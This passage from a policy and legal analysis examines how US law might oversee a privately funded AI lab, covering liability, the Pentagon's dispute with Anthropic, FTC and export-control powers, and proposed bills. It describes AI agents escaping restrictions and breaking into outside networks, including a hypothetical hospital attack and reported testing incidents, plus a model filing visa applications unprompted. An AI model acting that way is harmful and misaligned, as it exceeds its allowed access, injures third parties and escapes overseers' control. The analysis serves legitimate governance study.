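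The example lab has none of these protections. Only the government can claim the state secrets privilege. Trade secrecy would help little, because the lab would normally have to show relevant secrets to the other side's lawyers. The lab has no government specifications to support a contractor defence, and no agency has promised to pay its losses. The government could still enter a private lawsuit and claim the privilege, as it did when former prisoners sued Jeppesen, a Boeing subsidiary, over secret CIA flights. It might do so here if officials decided that the lab's model had military importance.

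Suppose one of the lab's AI agents escapes its restrictions during training and breaks into a hospital's network. The hospital loses its records for two days, and a patient dies after the ambulance carrying them has to go to another hospital. The table shows who could sue over this accident and some other harms.

| Who might sue | Harm | Evidence needed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital | Repairs and lost income | Its own network logs and the lab's records | Tracing the attack, and limits on negligence claims for purely financial loss |
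| The patient's family | Death | Medical records and expert testimony | Proving that the delay caused the death |
| An injured employee of the lab | Injury at work | Workplace records | Workers' compensation usually replaces a lawsuit |
| An author | Copying of books for training | The lab's training data | Nobody outside can question the model to see what it has copied |
| A worried neighbour | None so far | The lab's test results | Federal courts require an actual or imminent injury |

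The hospital would first have to find out whom to sue. Even a developer that investigates can have difficulty tracing an attack to its own agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. The example lab might never investigate, or might discover its role and not disclose it.

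The hospital could sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court for a subpoena to the company that rented out the servers used in the attack. Once it had identified the lab, it would need enough facts to make its claim plausible before it could demand the lab's logs and emails and question the staff under oath. It would also have to persuade a jury that the lab had been careless, and courts have barely begun to decide what reasonable care means for an AI agent. The main federal hacking law lets victims sue intruders but excludes claims for negligently designed software.

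With a tip from an employee and probable cause, criminal investigators could obtain a warrant without waiting for a lawsuit, as they did at Rocky Flats. Anyone who destroyed records to obstruct them could face up to 20 years in prison. But federal hacking crimes generally require a person to break in on purpose, so an accidental break-in might not qualify. Prosecutors would have a better case if managers had learned that their AI agents were attacking other computers and let them continue. Rockwell lacked required waste permits, but prosecutors could not bring a similar case against the lab, since federal law requires no licence to train a model.

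The lab could pay for many accidents. If it has $4 billion of its $5 billion left, it could pay a hospital $50 million. At $10 million a death, it could compensate the families of 400 people. But if its agent caused a power failure that cost $20 billion, the victims would recover at most 20 per cent. The investors would lose their stakes, but limited liability normally protects the rest of their wealth. The lab has no revenue, so unless it raises more money, it can pay less each year, while its models presumably become more capable.

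### The objection that liability comes too late

People can sue for damages only after someone has been harmed. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article about Anthropic's plan to sell shares, argues that liability insurance, bonds and compensation funds work only if money can repair the damage. It concludes that catastrophic risks require licences, independent testing and a power to halt the work before harm occurs.

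The prospect of a lawsuit can change a lab's behaviour before an accident. A lab that expects to pay $50 million for an attack on a hospital has good reason to spend $5 million on preventing one. But this incentive stops growing once the likely damages exceed the lab's assets. If the lab has $4 billion left, it would lose all of it in either a $4 billion disaster or a $400 billion one. Liability therefore deals better with ordinary accidents than with the catastrophes that worry most supporters of a government project.

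A court can also issue an injunction before any harm occurs. To get one, a plaintiff must show that serious harm is imminent, and people outside the example lab do not know enough about its research to show this. A sponsor with access to the test results could order a halt much earlier, if it wanted to.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon instead used its power as a customer to press Anthropic to drop two restrictions on the use of its AI model, Claude.

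Anthropic already had much of what a sponsored lab would have. The Pentagon had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon also awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company had no technical means of enforcing these terms and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

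In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous lethal weapons and surveillance. It said that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI could do. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

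Anthropic refused. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Because Hegseth had relied on two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. She held that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose such broad penalties. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this law required only a reasonable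 concern about national security. The judges accepted the Pentagon's fear that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, and did not require proof that Anthropic meant harm.

As of 20 November 2026, the second designation is still in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on television on 20 November that Anthropic was still a risk because of its terms of service (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*).

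The Pentagon has a serious argument that a company selling to the military should not hold "a private veto over lawful operations", in the words of a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government. An unreliable model could also endanger soldiers. But the Pentagon's demand concerned what it could do with Claude, not how Anthropic trained it or tested it for dangers to the public. Seventeen former national security officials warned the appeals court that companies will hesitate to adopt safeguards if the Pentagon can punish them for it, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

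The pressure also failed to change Anthropic's position. The company told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but when it went public in November, investors valued it at almost $2 trillion, and the $200 million agreement is about 0.01 per cent of that.

The example lab sells nothing to the government or its contractors, so it would lose no sales from a ban on its products. Hegseth's wider order would have been more dangerous to it, because large cloud companies hold defence contracts and would have had to stop renting it computers. Judge Lin held that this order exceeded what the law allowed.

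## The view that existing federal powers already reach the lab

The Pentagon was a customer of Anthropic, but other parts of the government can make demands of companies that sell them nothing. Congress can subpoena a company, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order it to report on its business, and the Commerce Department can restrict who uses its technology. If these general powers are enough, the government can oversee the example lab without sponsoring it.

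The fullest survey of these powers is *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 memo from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal research group. LawAI considered whether the government could license advanced AI hardware, training and release without a new law, and its short answer was "no". But licensing an industry is far more ambitious than learning about one lab and restraining it, and several of the powers look usable for that narrower purpose.

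LawAI also suggests attaching safety conditions to federal contracts and forbidding contractors to deal with companies that ignore the conditions. The example lab's cloud provider would then have to choose between the lab and the government, much as under Hegseth's order against Anthropic. LawAI thinks this approach would probably survive in court. That looks optimistic given Judge Lin's ruling on Hegseth's order, although a general safety rule would be easier to defend than a penalty aimed at one critic.

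### Congressional subpoenas

A congressional committee can demand a private company's documents and question its executives under oath. The subject must be one on which Congress could legislate, but the committee doesn't need evidence of an offence. In McGrain v. Daugherty (1927), the Supreme Court upheld this power against a bank president whom a Senate committee wanted to question about the Justice Department. In Watkins v. United States (1957), the Court added that Congress may not expose private affairs for the sake of exposure. A committee considering an AI bill could easily meet that test.

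The committee may publish what it receives, including trade secrets. Courts rarely block a subpoena in advance, so an unwilling lab would have to defy the committee and risk contempt. The full House or Senate can vote to refer the case to a federal prosecutor, who may decline to bring charges. A conviction carries up to a year in prison. The Senate can also ask a court to order the lab to comply.

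The Senate used its subpoena power against Backpage, a website for classified advertisements. In October 2015 a subcommittee investigating sex trafficking subpoenaed Backpage's chief executive, who refused to hand over the documents. The Senate voted 96 to 0 in March 2016 to sue to enforce the subpoena, its first such lawsuit in more than 20 years, and a judge ordered him to comply that August. The subcommittee published its findings in January 2017, and Backpage closed its adult section within hours.

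The Backpage case shows that Congress can compel a private company to hand over its files. But it took ten months to get from the subpoena to a court order, and the example lab could complete three more 100-day training runs in that time. Congress also cannot order the lab to stop without passing a law, so until then it would have to rely mainly on publicity. Publicity would put less pressure on the lab than on Backpage, because the lab depends only on its investors and suppliers, not on advertisers or the public.

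### The Federal Trade Commission

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the commission order companies to file special reports on their business. The reports can include confidential information, and the FTC does not have to allege wrongdoing, as LawAI notes. In 2024 the FTC used this power to study partnerships between large cloud companies and AI developers. It could order the example lab to list its training runs, safety tests and accidents. The lab has no sales, but it buys computing and hires staff, so it would struggle to argue that its business does not affect commerce.

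The FTC's current investigation of AI companies has a different purpose, which is to examine unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). It began in the summer of 2026, and the FTC confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. In October the FTC sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. They cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, which relies on a single source who spoke to Axios. The source expected the FTC to question the two companies' top executives and later to send demands to other AI companies.

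These subpoenas are part of a search for violations, unlike an order for a special report. The FTC had not said whether it had found any violations when *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) described the investigation.

The FTC would have trouble bringing a case against the example lab. A deceptive practice has to be likely to mislead consumers, and the lab tells consumers nothing. An unfair practice has to cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC could argue that an escaped agent injures the patients of the hospital it attacks. But LawAI's argument for using this test against careless AI development concerns models sold to the public, and commentators have called consumer protection an awkward tool for national security risks.

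If the FTC did win, it could do more than impose a fine. In several cases it has reached settlements that required companies to delete models built with illegally collected data. Other settlements required security improvements and outside audits. If the example lab had trained its model on stolen medical records, the FTC might be able to make it destroy the model.

### The Defense Production Act

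The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president direct private industry for national defence, a term Congress has repeatedly widened. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Officials can demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The prison term would matter to a lab's managers even if the lab had $5 billion and the fine meant little to it.

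The Commerce Department has mostly used section 705 to survey industries important to defence. Each survey recorded the state of an industry at one moment, and by the time of LawAI's memo the department had not surveyed the AI industry since 1994. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, directed Commerce to require continuous reporting from developers of powerful models. They had to report on their training, security and safety tests, and on who held the models' weights, the learned numbers needed to run them.

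In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make this reporting routine. Every quarter, a company would report any training run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to conduct within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The example lab's run was three times the threshold, so the lab would have had to report it before training began.

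The rule never took effect. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finalized the rule. But section 705 is part of a statute, so a president could order a similar survey without a new law.

The survey would face two legal doubts. First, the Act is temporary, and its 2019 renewal ran to September 2025. Section 705 provides that its own powers last two years after the Act ends, so they would continue until September 2027 even without another renewal. A company might argue, however, that the Act's expiry clause overrides this provision. Second, critics argue that the Act is about production rather than restriction. LawAI finds this unconvincing, but concedes that continuous reporting in peacetime is unusual. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected that even ordinary peacetime surveys would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners.

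Another part of the Act, which lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, might stop a project. The government could in theory reserve scarce chips for labs that meet its safety conditions, and the example lab needs chips both to run its model and to train the next one. But no president has allocated goods in this way since the end of the Cold War, and LawAI considers such aggressive use unlikely. LawAI is even more doubtful about a 1934 communications law that lets a president shut down or seize certain electronic devices in a national emergency, because no president has used that provision and a court might not apply it to data centres.

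### Export controls

Export controls gave the government its most direct power over an AI lab in 2026. The Commerce Department keeps a list of goods, software and technology that companies need a licence to export. Under its rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Commerce can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs.

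On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers to comply.

Mythos is a model with unusual hacking abilities, and Fable is a version of it with added safeguards for the public. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that a trusted partner of the government, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that similar ones worked on other companies' models. Commerce lifted the export controls on 30 June. *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (Outlook Business,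 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

This episode is the best evidence for the view that existing powers are enough. Within hours, Commerce restricted a private company's internal use of its own models without a contract or a new law, and it obtained promises about the company's future work. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the restriction and a similar request to OpenAI as a de facto licensing scheme.

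The legal basis for the Commerce Department's letter was uncertain. The letter relied on a power to control emerging technologies and a rule about foreign military intelligence, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether this was enough, because the letter restricted the models rather than a specific controlled output. It adds that the department has previously said that potential access to technology does not count as a release. Commerce might have had a stronger case if it had formally added the models to its control list.

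Secrecy would weaken one of the example lab's defences. Courts in the 1990s struck down export rules against publishing encryption software because they restricted free speech. Today's rules mostly avoid this problem by exempting published software, but the lab's model is unpublished, so it isn't exempt. The lab's lawyers would also find it harder to argue that the government was censoring speech.

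If 20 of the lab's 80 employees were foreign nationals, a letter like Anthropic's would immediately cut them off from the model, but the other 60 could keep using it and train its successor. The lab has no customers to lose, so it would be under less pressure to negotiate. It might need a licence to give staff at a London office access to the model. In January 2025 Commerce issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the unpublished weights of many models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but that May it announced that it would not enforce the rule.

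### Foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign investments that might endanger national security. It can impose conditions on a deal or recommend that the president block or reverse it. According to LawAI, presidents blocked six deals between 2012 and mid-2024, all involving Chinese investors. Three of the target companies made semiconductors or equipment to make them.

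Since 2018 the committee has also been able to review some minority investments in companies with sensitive technology, if the investor gains a board seat, a say in important decisions or access to unpublished technical information. If a foreign government's fund put $1 billion into the example lab and received a board seat, the committee could ask what the lab was building and who could see it. It might require the lab to deny the fund access to the model's weights and to let a monitor verify this.

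But the committee may address only risks that arise from the foreign investment. It could not require the lab to test its model better for dangers that would exist even if Americans owned all of it. The lab could also avoid review by raising its $5 billion from Americans.

### Securities fraud

The ban on securities fraud covers private share sales as well as public ones. A company breaks the law if it knowingly or recklessly deceives investors about something important to their decision. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can subpoena records and sue, and the Justice Department can prosecute.

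Theranos, a blood-testing company, raised more than $700 million from private investors while keeping its technology secret. The SEC charged its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, with fraud in 2018, and a judge later sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison for defrauding investors. But the SEC acted more than two years after *The Wall Street Journal* reported, with help from former employees, that the technology did not work properly. Clinical laboratory inspectors, who had authority because Theranos tested patients' blood, had acted sooner. The example lab has no patients or other customers who would bring it under such a regulator's authority.

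Securities law also usually allows a company to stay silent. In Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under the main antifraud rule over a pure omission, one that does not make another statement misleading. The example lab would risk a fraud case if it told investors that its agents had never escaped after one had escaped and attacked a hospital. Telling them about the attack in confidence would meet its duty under this law, but the hospital might still not know who had attacked it. Securities law would not stop a lab's research even if the lab truthfully told investors that the research might kill millions of people.

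### The powers applied to the example lab

| Power | What starts it | What officials could learn | Could it stop the research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional subpoena | A committee's decision to investigate | Almost anything relevant to possible legislation | No |
| FTC special report | An FTC order | Training runs, tests and accidents | No |
| FTC consumer case | Suspicion of an unfair or deceptive practice | Records relevant to the suspicion | Perhaps, but a case without customers would be difficult |
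| Section 705 survey | A decision by the president or Commerce | Training plans, security and test results | No |
| Export controls | A listed technology or an "is informed" letter | What the lab discloses in a licence application | Only work by foreign staff and offices |
| Foreign investment review | A foreign investor who gains control or certain rights | Owners, and the technology they could reach | It could block the investment |
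| Securities fraud law | A misleading statement to investors | Records relevant to the statement | No, though penalties could be heavy |

### Why officials look where there has been trouble

The main objection to relying on these powers is that most of them depend on an official already suspecting something. In 2026, for example, the FTC issued subpoenas after OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves disclosed incidents, and Commerce acted against Anthropic after a tip from a partner with access to its model. The example lab has no such partner and publishes no incident reports.

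The problem is partly one of attention rather than law. A committee or the FTC could ask every large lab the same general questions without suspecting any of them. The example lab would not be hard to find, since a company that raises $5 billion usually attracts press coverage and files a short notice of the share sale with the SEC. But officials have limited staff and little reason to choose a quiet lab over a company whose agents have just attacked someone. One set of answers would also soon be out of date.

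A recurring survey would address much of this objection. Under the rule Commerce proposed in 2024, a lab would have had to report training runs above a certain size, so officials would not have needed to suspect the lab or even know it existed. A company that lied would risk prosecution, because knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency can carry up to five years in prison. Officials could use the answers to decide where to send subpoenas or an export control letter.

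Officials would still have no standard for judging the answers to the survey. If the example lab reported that its agent had escaped twice in tests, Commerce would have no federal rule for deciding whether two escapes were too many. Officials who found the risk unacceptable could restrict the foreign staff, but they would have no clear power to order the others to stop.

### Executive Order 14409 and the voluntary testing agreements

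The Trump administration has so far relied mainly on voluntary arrangements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024 to share models with the government for testing before release, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation coordinates the tests.

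On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It told officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days but named no companies as members. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier version of the order set the period at 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

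The example lab has no plans to release its model to anyone, so the 30 days would never begin. The lab could ask the government to assess a model still under development, but the order does not require it to. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing of AI development or release. Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic ten days later under separate export law.

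### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four commitments. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised access to computers, and appoint an internal team to check that the monitoring works. An external auditor will examine the same controls, and an independent board committee will receive the reports.

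These commitments begin with training, so they would suit the example lab much better than a review before release. But the Accord does not require anyone to give the auditor's findings to the government, and it sets no penalty for breaking a promise. The FTC might treat a signatory's broken public promise as deception, as it has with broken promises in privacy policies. Labs that have not signed the Accord, such as the example lab, have no obligations under it.

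On 9 October the administration appeared to go further. Anthropic had told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website during testing. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a new group of senior officials, then declared that all AI companies must report and fix such incidents (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The group called this a national security obligation but specified no penalty or means of enforcement.

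Eight days later its head, Jay Clayton, said the group was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The group's recommendations are due by 1 February 2027. Until the government turns the declaration into a rule under some statute, the example lab could probably ignore it without breaking federal law, though state AI laws may impose their own reporting duties.

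## The view that new law must attach to building the model

Under existing law, officials can question the example lab but have no clear way to stop it. Some researchers, legislators and AI executives therefore want new duties that begin when a developer trains a powerful model or starts to use it internally, even if the developer has no income or customers.

### The case for starting before release

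Most AI rules begin at release, when strangers can first misuse a model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that these rules miss the period when a lab uses its most capable model only internally. Outside researchers understand a model least during that period. Apollo worries that a lab might use such a model to automate its own research, and that people could lose control of it, or a small group could gain enormous power, before anyone outside noticed. It acknowledges that outsiders know little about how labs use their models internally, which makes the danger hard to measure.

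*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that releasing a model brings rough accountability, because the public sees problems and companies often respond with improvements. A model used only internally may have more access to the company's systems than any customer's copy, but no outsider can complain about it. OpenAI's agents were still in testing when they attacked Hugging Face.

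### Bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. It would apply to developers once they take steps to start training a model that needs more than 10^26 operations. They would have to join a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Those that refused would have to pay at least $1 million a day. The department would recommend permanent rules to Congress within 360 days, and the program would end after seven years.

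The example lab's training run was three times the threshold, but the bill has two weaknesses when applied to this lab. It covers models "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", and the lab could argue that a model used only by its own staff falls outside that phrase. The bill also prohibits only deployment, which it defines as giving access to people outside the developer's custody. If the lab refused to cooperate, it could keep using its model and, with $4 billion left, pay the minimum fine of $365 million a year for almost 11 years, although the bill sets no maximum.

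Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) pointed out that the bill provides no new funding and called the duty to supply information a de facto regulatory scheme. As of June 2026, the bill had not advanced since it was referred to a committee, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. A broader draft bill from Senator Blackburn's office includes, under the same headings, an evaluation program and an obligation to participate.

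Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on models that take at least 10^25 operations to train until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is ready. During the pause, nobody could train or adjust such a model except to remove dangerous abilities or disable it, according to Teknofilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno*. After the pause, developers would need the department's permission to build one. The department could also order them to disconnect a model from the internet or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

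This bill would stop the example lab's main work, since the lab's run used 30 times the threshold. The permanent ban also covers some precursor abilities, including substantially accelerating AI research, so a lab could break the law without releasing anything.

The Senate and House versions, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were still in committee after the November elections, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that any bill Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, but that Sanders intends to revive his in the new Congress.

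Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats in the new Congress, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, at least 11 Republican senators would have to join them. Wiblin sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports to Congress.

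### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed five elements for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models and could block training and internal use as well as release. Evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's.

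The fourth element is a waiting period before a significantly more capable model may help build its successors. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion article hostile to the plan, reports a suggested initial length of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. If the example lab trained a model every 100 days and needed each one's help to start the next, a 90-day wait would cut its pace from more than three models a year to about two.

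Under the fifth element, an agency would set capability thresholds and block models that crossed them without adequate safety and security. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, says that this power and the testing power together come close to a licence to train.

Amodei's plan goes further than the *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) published in June. The framework called for reports on the risks of internal use, but its suggested penalties for dangerous models were mostly limits on deployment. It also covered only developers that exceed 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The example lab has no revenue and spent about $420 million on its training run, so it could train two such models in a year and might still be exempt.

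OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day as Amodei. OpenAI wants limits on how far AI may surpass people, and wants developers to show sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. The first test would be monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. Parekh notes that OpenAI names no government role and no means of enforcement. An earlier OpenAI proposal also gave the evaluator no power to block a model's deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

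*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that reactions to Amodei's essay outside Anthropic were chilly. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Casar replied that slowing down was not enough and Congress must ban AI too powerful to control. Hot Air objected that the law would bind American labs while Chinese ones continued. Amodei's answer is to keep restricting chip exports to China while seeking an agreement with it.

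### The components of a building-based law

No single proposal would restore everything a sponsor can do. The table divides the task into six components.

| Component | Sponsor's power it would replace | Trigger | Closest proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of training runs | Knowledge of a project it ordered | Planned computing above a threshold | Permission to develop, in the Sanders-Casar bill |
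| Reports on internal use | Progress reports | First internal use, then fixed dates and incidents | Amodei's risk assessments |
| Right of inspection | Access to records, tests and staff | Registration | Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
| Cleared inspectors who keep trade secrets | Program officials with clearances | An inspection | Amodei's embedded evaluators |
| Confidential reports to legislators | Special access program reports | A yearly date or a serious incident | None in full |
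| Power to halt | Stop-work orders and termination | A dangerous ability without safeguards | Amodei's plan and the Sanders-Casar bill |

Officials would learn from registration that a lab exists. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill lacks an explicit duty to register, so the Department of Energy might have to discover the example lab before it could request anything. Officials could check a register against the records of cloud companies and chip sellers, which could hardly overlook an order as large as the example lab's. California's failed S.B. 1047 is a precedent, since it would have placed duties on computing providers as well as developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

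The trigger for reports on internal use is harder to define. Staff may try early versions of a model while its training continues, so "first use" has no obvious date. A law could require reports from the time staff first use the model for anything except testing it. Anthropic suggests a risk report every six months and a report of any critical safety incident within 15 days. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that any reporting rule can be written so that a determined company can't game it.

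A right of inspection matters because officials who had only a model's weights could test its capabilities but could not see what the staff allow it to do. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give officials the model itself, but it does not mention visits or interviews with staff.

The inspectors would need clearances if their tests used classified information about weapons or hacking. The lab might then have trouble learning the results. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, developers would receive a formal report on tests that may be classified, but the example lab has no facility clearance, so the department would have to sponsor one or write an unclassified version of the report. To protect trade secrets, Anthropic's framework would forbid evaluators to copy or disclose details such as a model's architecture, but they would otherwise generally be free to publish their concerns.

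A law could also require the agency to brief the senior members of named committees in confidence, as the Pentagon does for its most secret programs. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give Congress only general findings and recommendations. Legislators could not cut a private lab's budget, but they could change the law or press the agency to act.

The power to halt work would differ most from a sponsor's. A contractor that obeys a stop-work order can usually recover the extra cost from the government. The example lab would have to pay for its own idle chips and staff, so it would have more reason to fight the order. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes a start-up founder who complains that Amodei proposes no checks on the officials who would hold this power. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes that concern reasonable. Anthropic's June framework offers some possible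 checks. An agency might have to ask a court for each remedy, or might be allowed to act only on listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. Court approval would slow the agency down, so the framework would permit temporary orders when a catastrophe is imminent.

### Inspections and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In New York v. Burger (1987), police had inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles. The Supreme Court upheld the search because the state closely regulated junkyards, and it set three conditions for inspecting closely regulated businesses without a warrant. The inspection must serve a substantial government interest, requiring a warrant must be likely to frustrate that interest, and the statute must limit inspectors' discretion clearly enough to substitute for a warrant.

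In City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), hotel owners challenged a rule that let police read their guest registers on demand. The Supreme Court struck it down by five votes to four, because owners who refused could be arrested before a neutral decision-maker had heard their objection. The majority also observed that the Court had recognised only liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards as closely regulated industries. Courts would probably hesitate to add AI development, which has little history of regulation.

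Congress could avoid most of this problem by letting a lab challenge a demand before any penalty starts, and by requiring a warrant for entry without consent. In Marshall v. Barlow's (1978), the Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant but do not need evidence of a violation to get one. A neutral plan for choosing which businesses to inspect is enough, such as a yearly visit to every registered lab. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill provides no hearing before its daily fine begins, so a court could well strike down the present wording under Patel.

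Waiting for a hearing gives a dishonest lab time to delete its logs. The Patel majority said that officers who reasonably suspect tampering may guard the records until the hearing, and a statute could also require labs to preserve them.

Permanent evaluators are harder to justify. Amodei models them on bank supervision, but banks accept examiners in return for a charter and insured deposits, and the example lab hasn't asked the government for anything.

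### Compelled speech, trade secrets and leaks

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and police categories such as hate speech. A lab could similarly object to having to publish its opinion on whether its model might cause a catastrophe. A requirement to report facts confidentially, such as the size of a training run or the date a model escaped, would be much easier to defend. Companies already give regulators such facts about tax, pollution and workplace injuries.

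Trade secrets can also be property. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), Monsanto had given the EPA research data to register its pesticides. The Supreme Court held that the government might owe compensation if it had promised to keep the data secret and then disclosed it or used it to help a competitor. But Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted after a 1978 law explained how the EPA would use such data, because it chose to accept those terms in return for registration.

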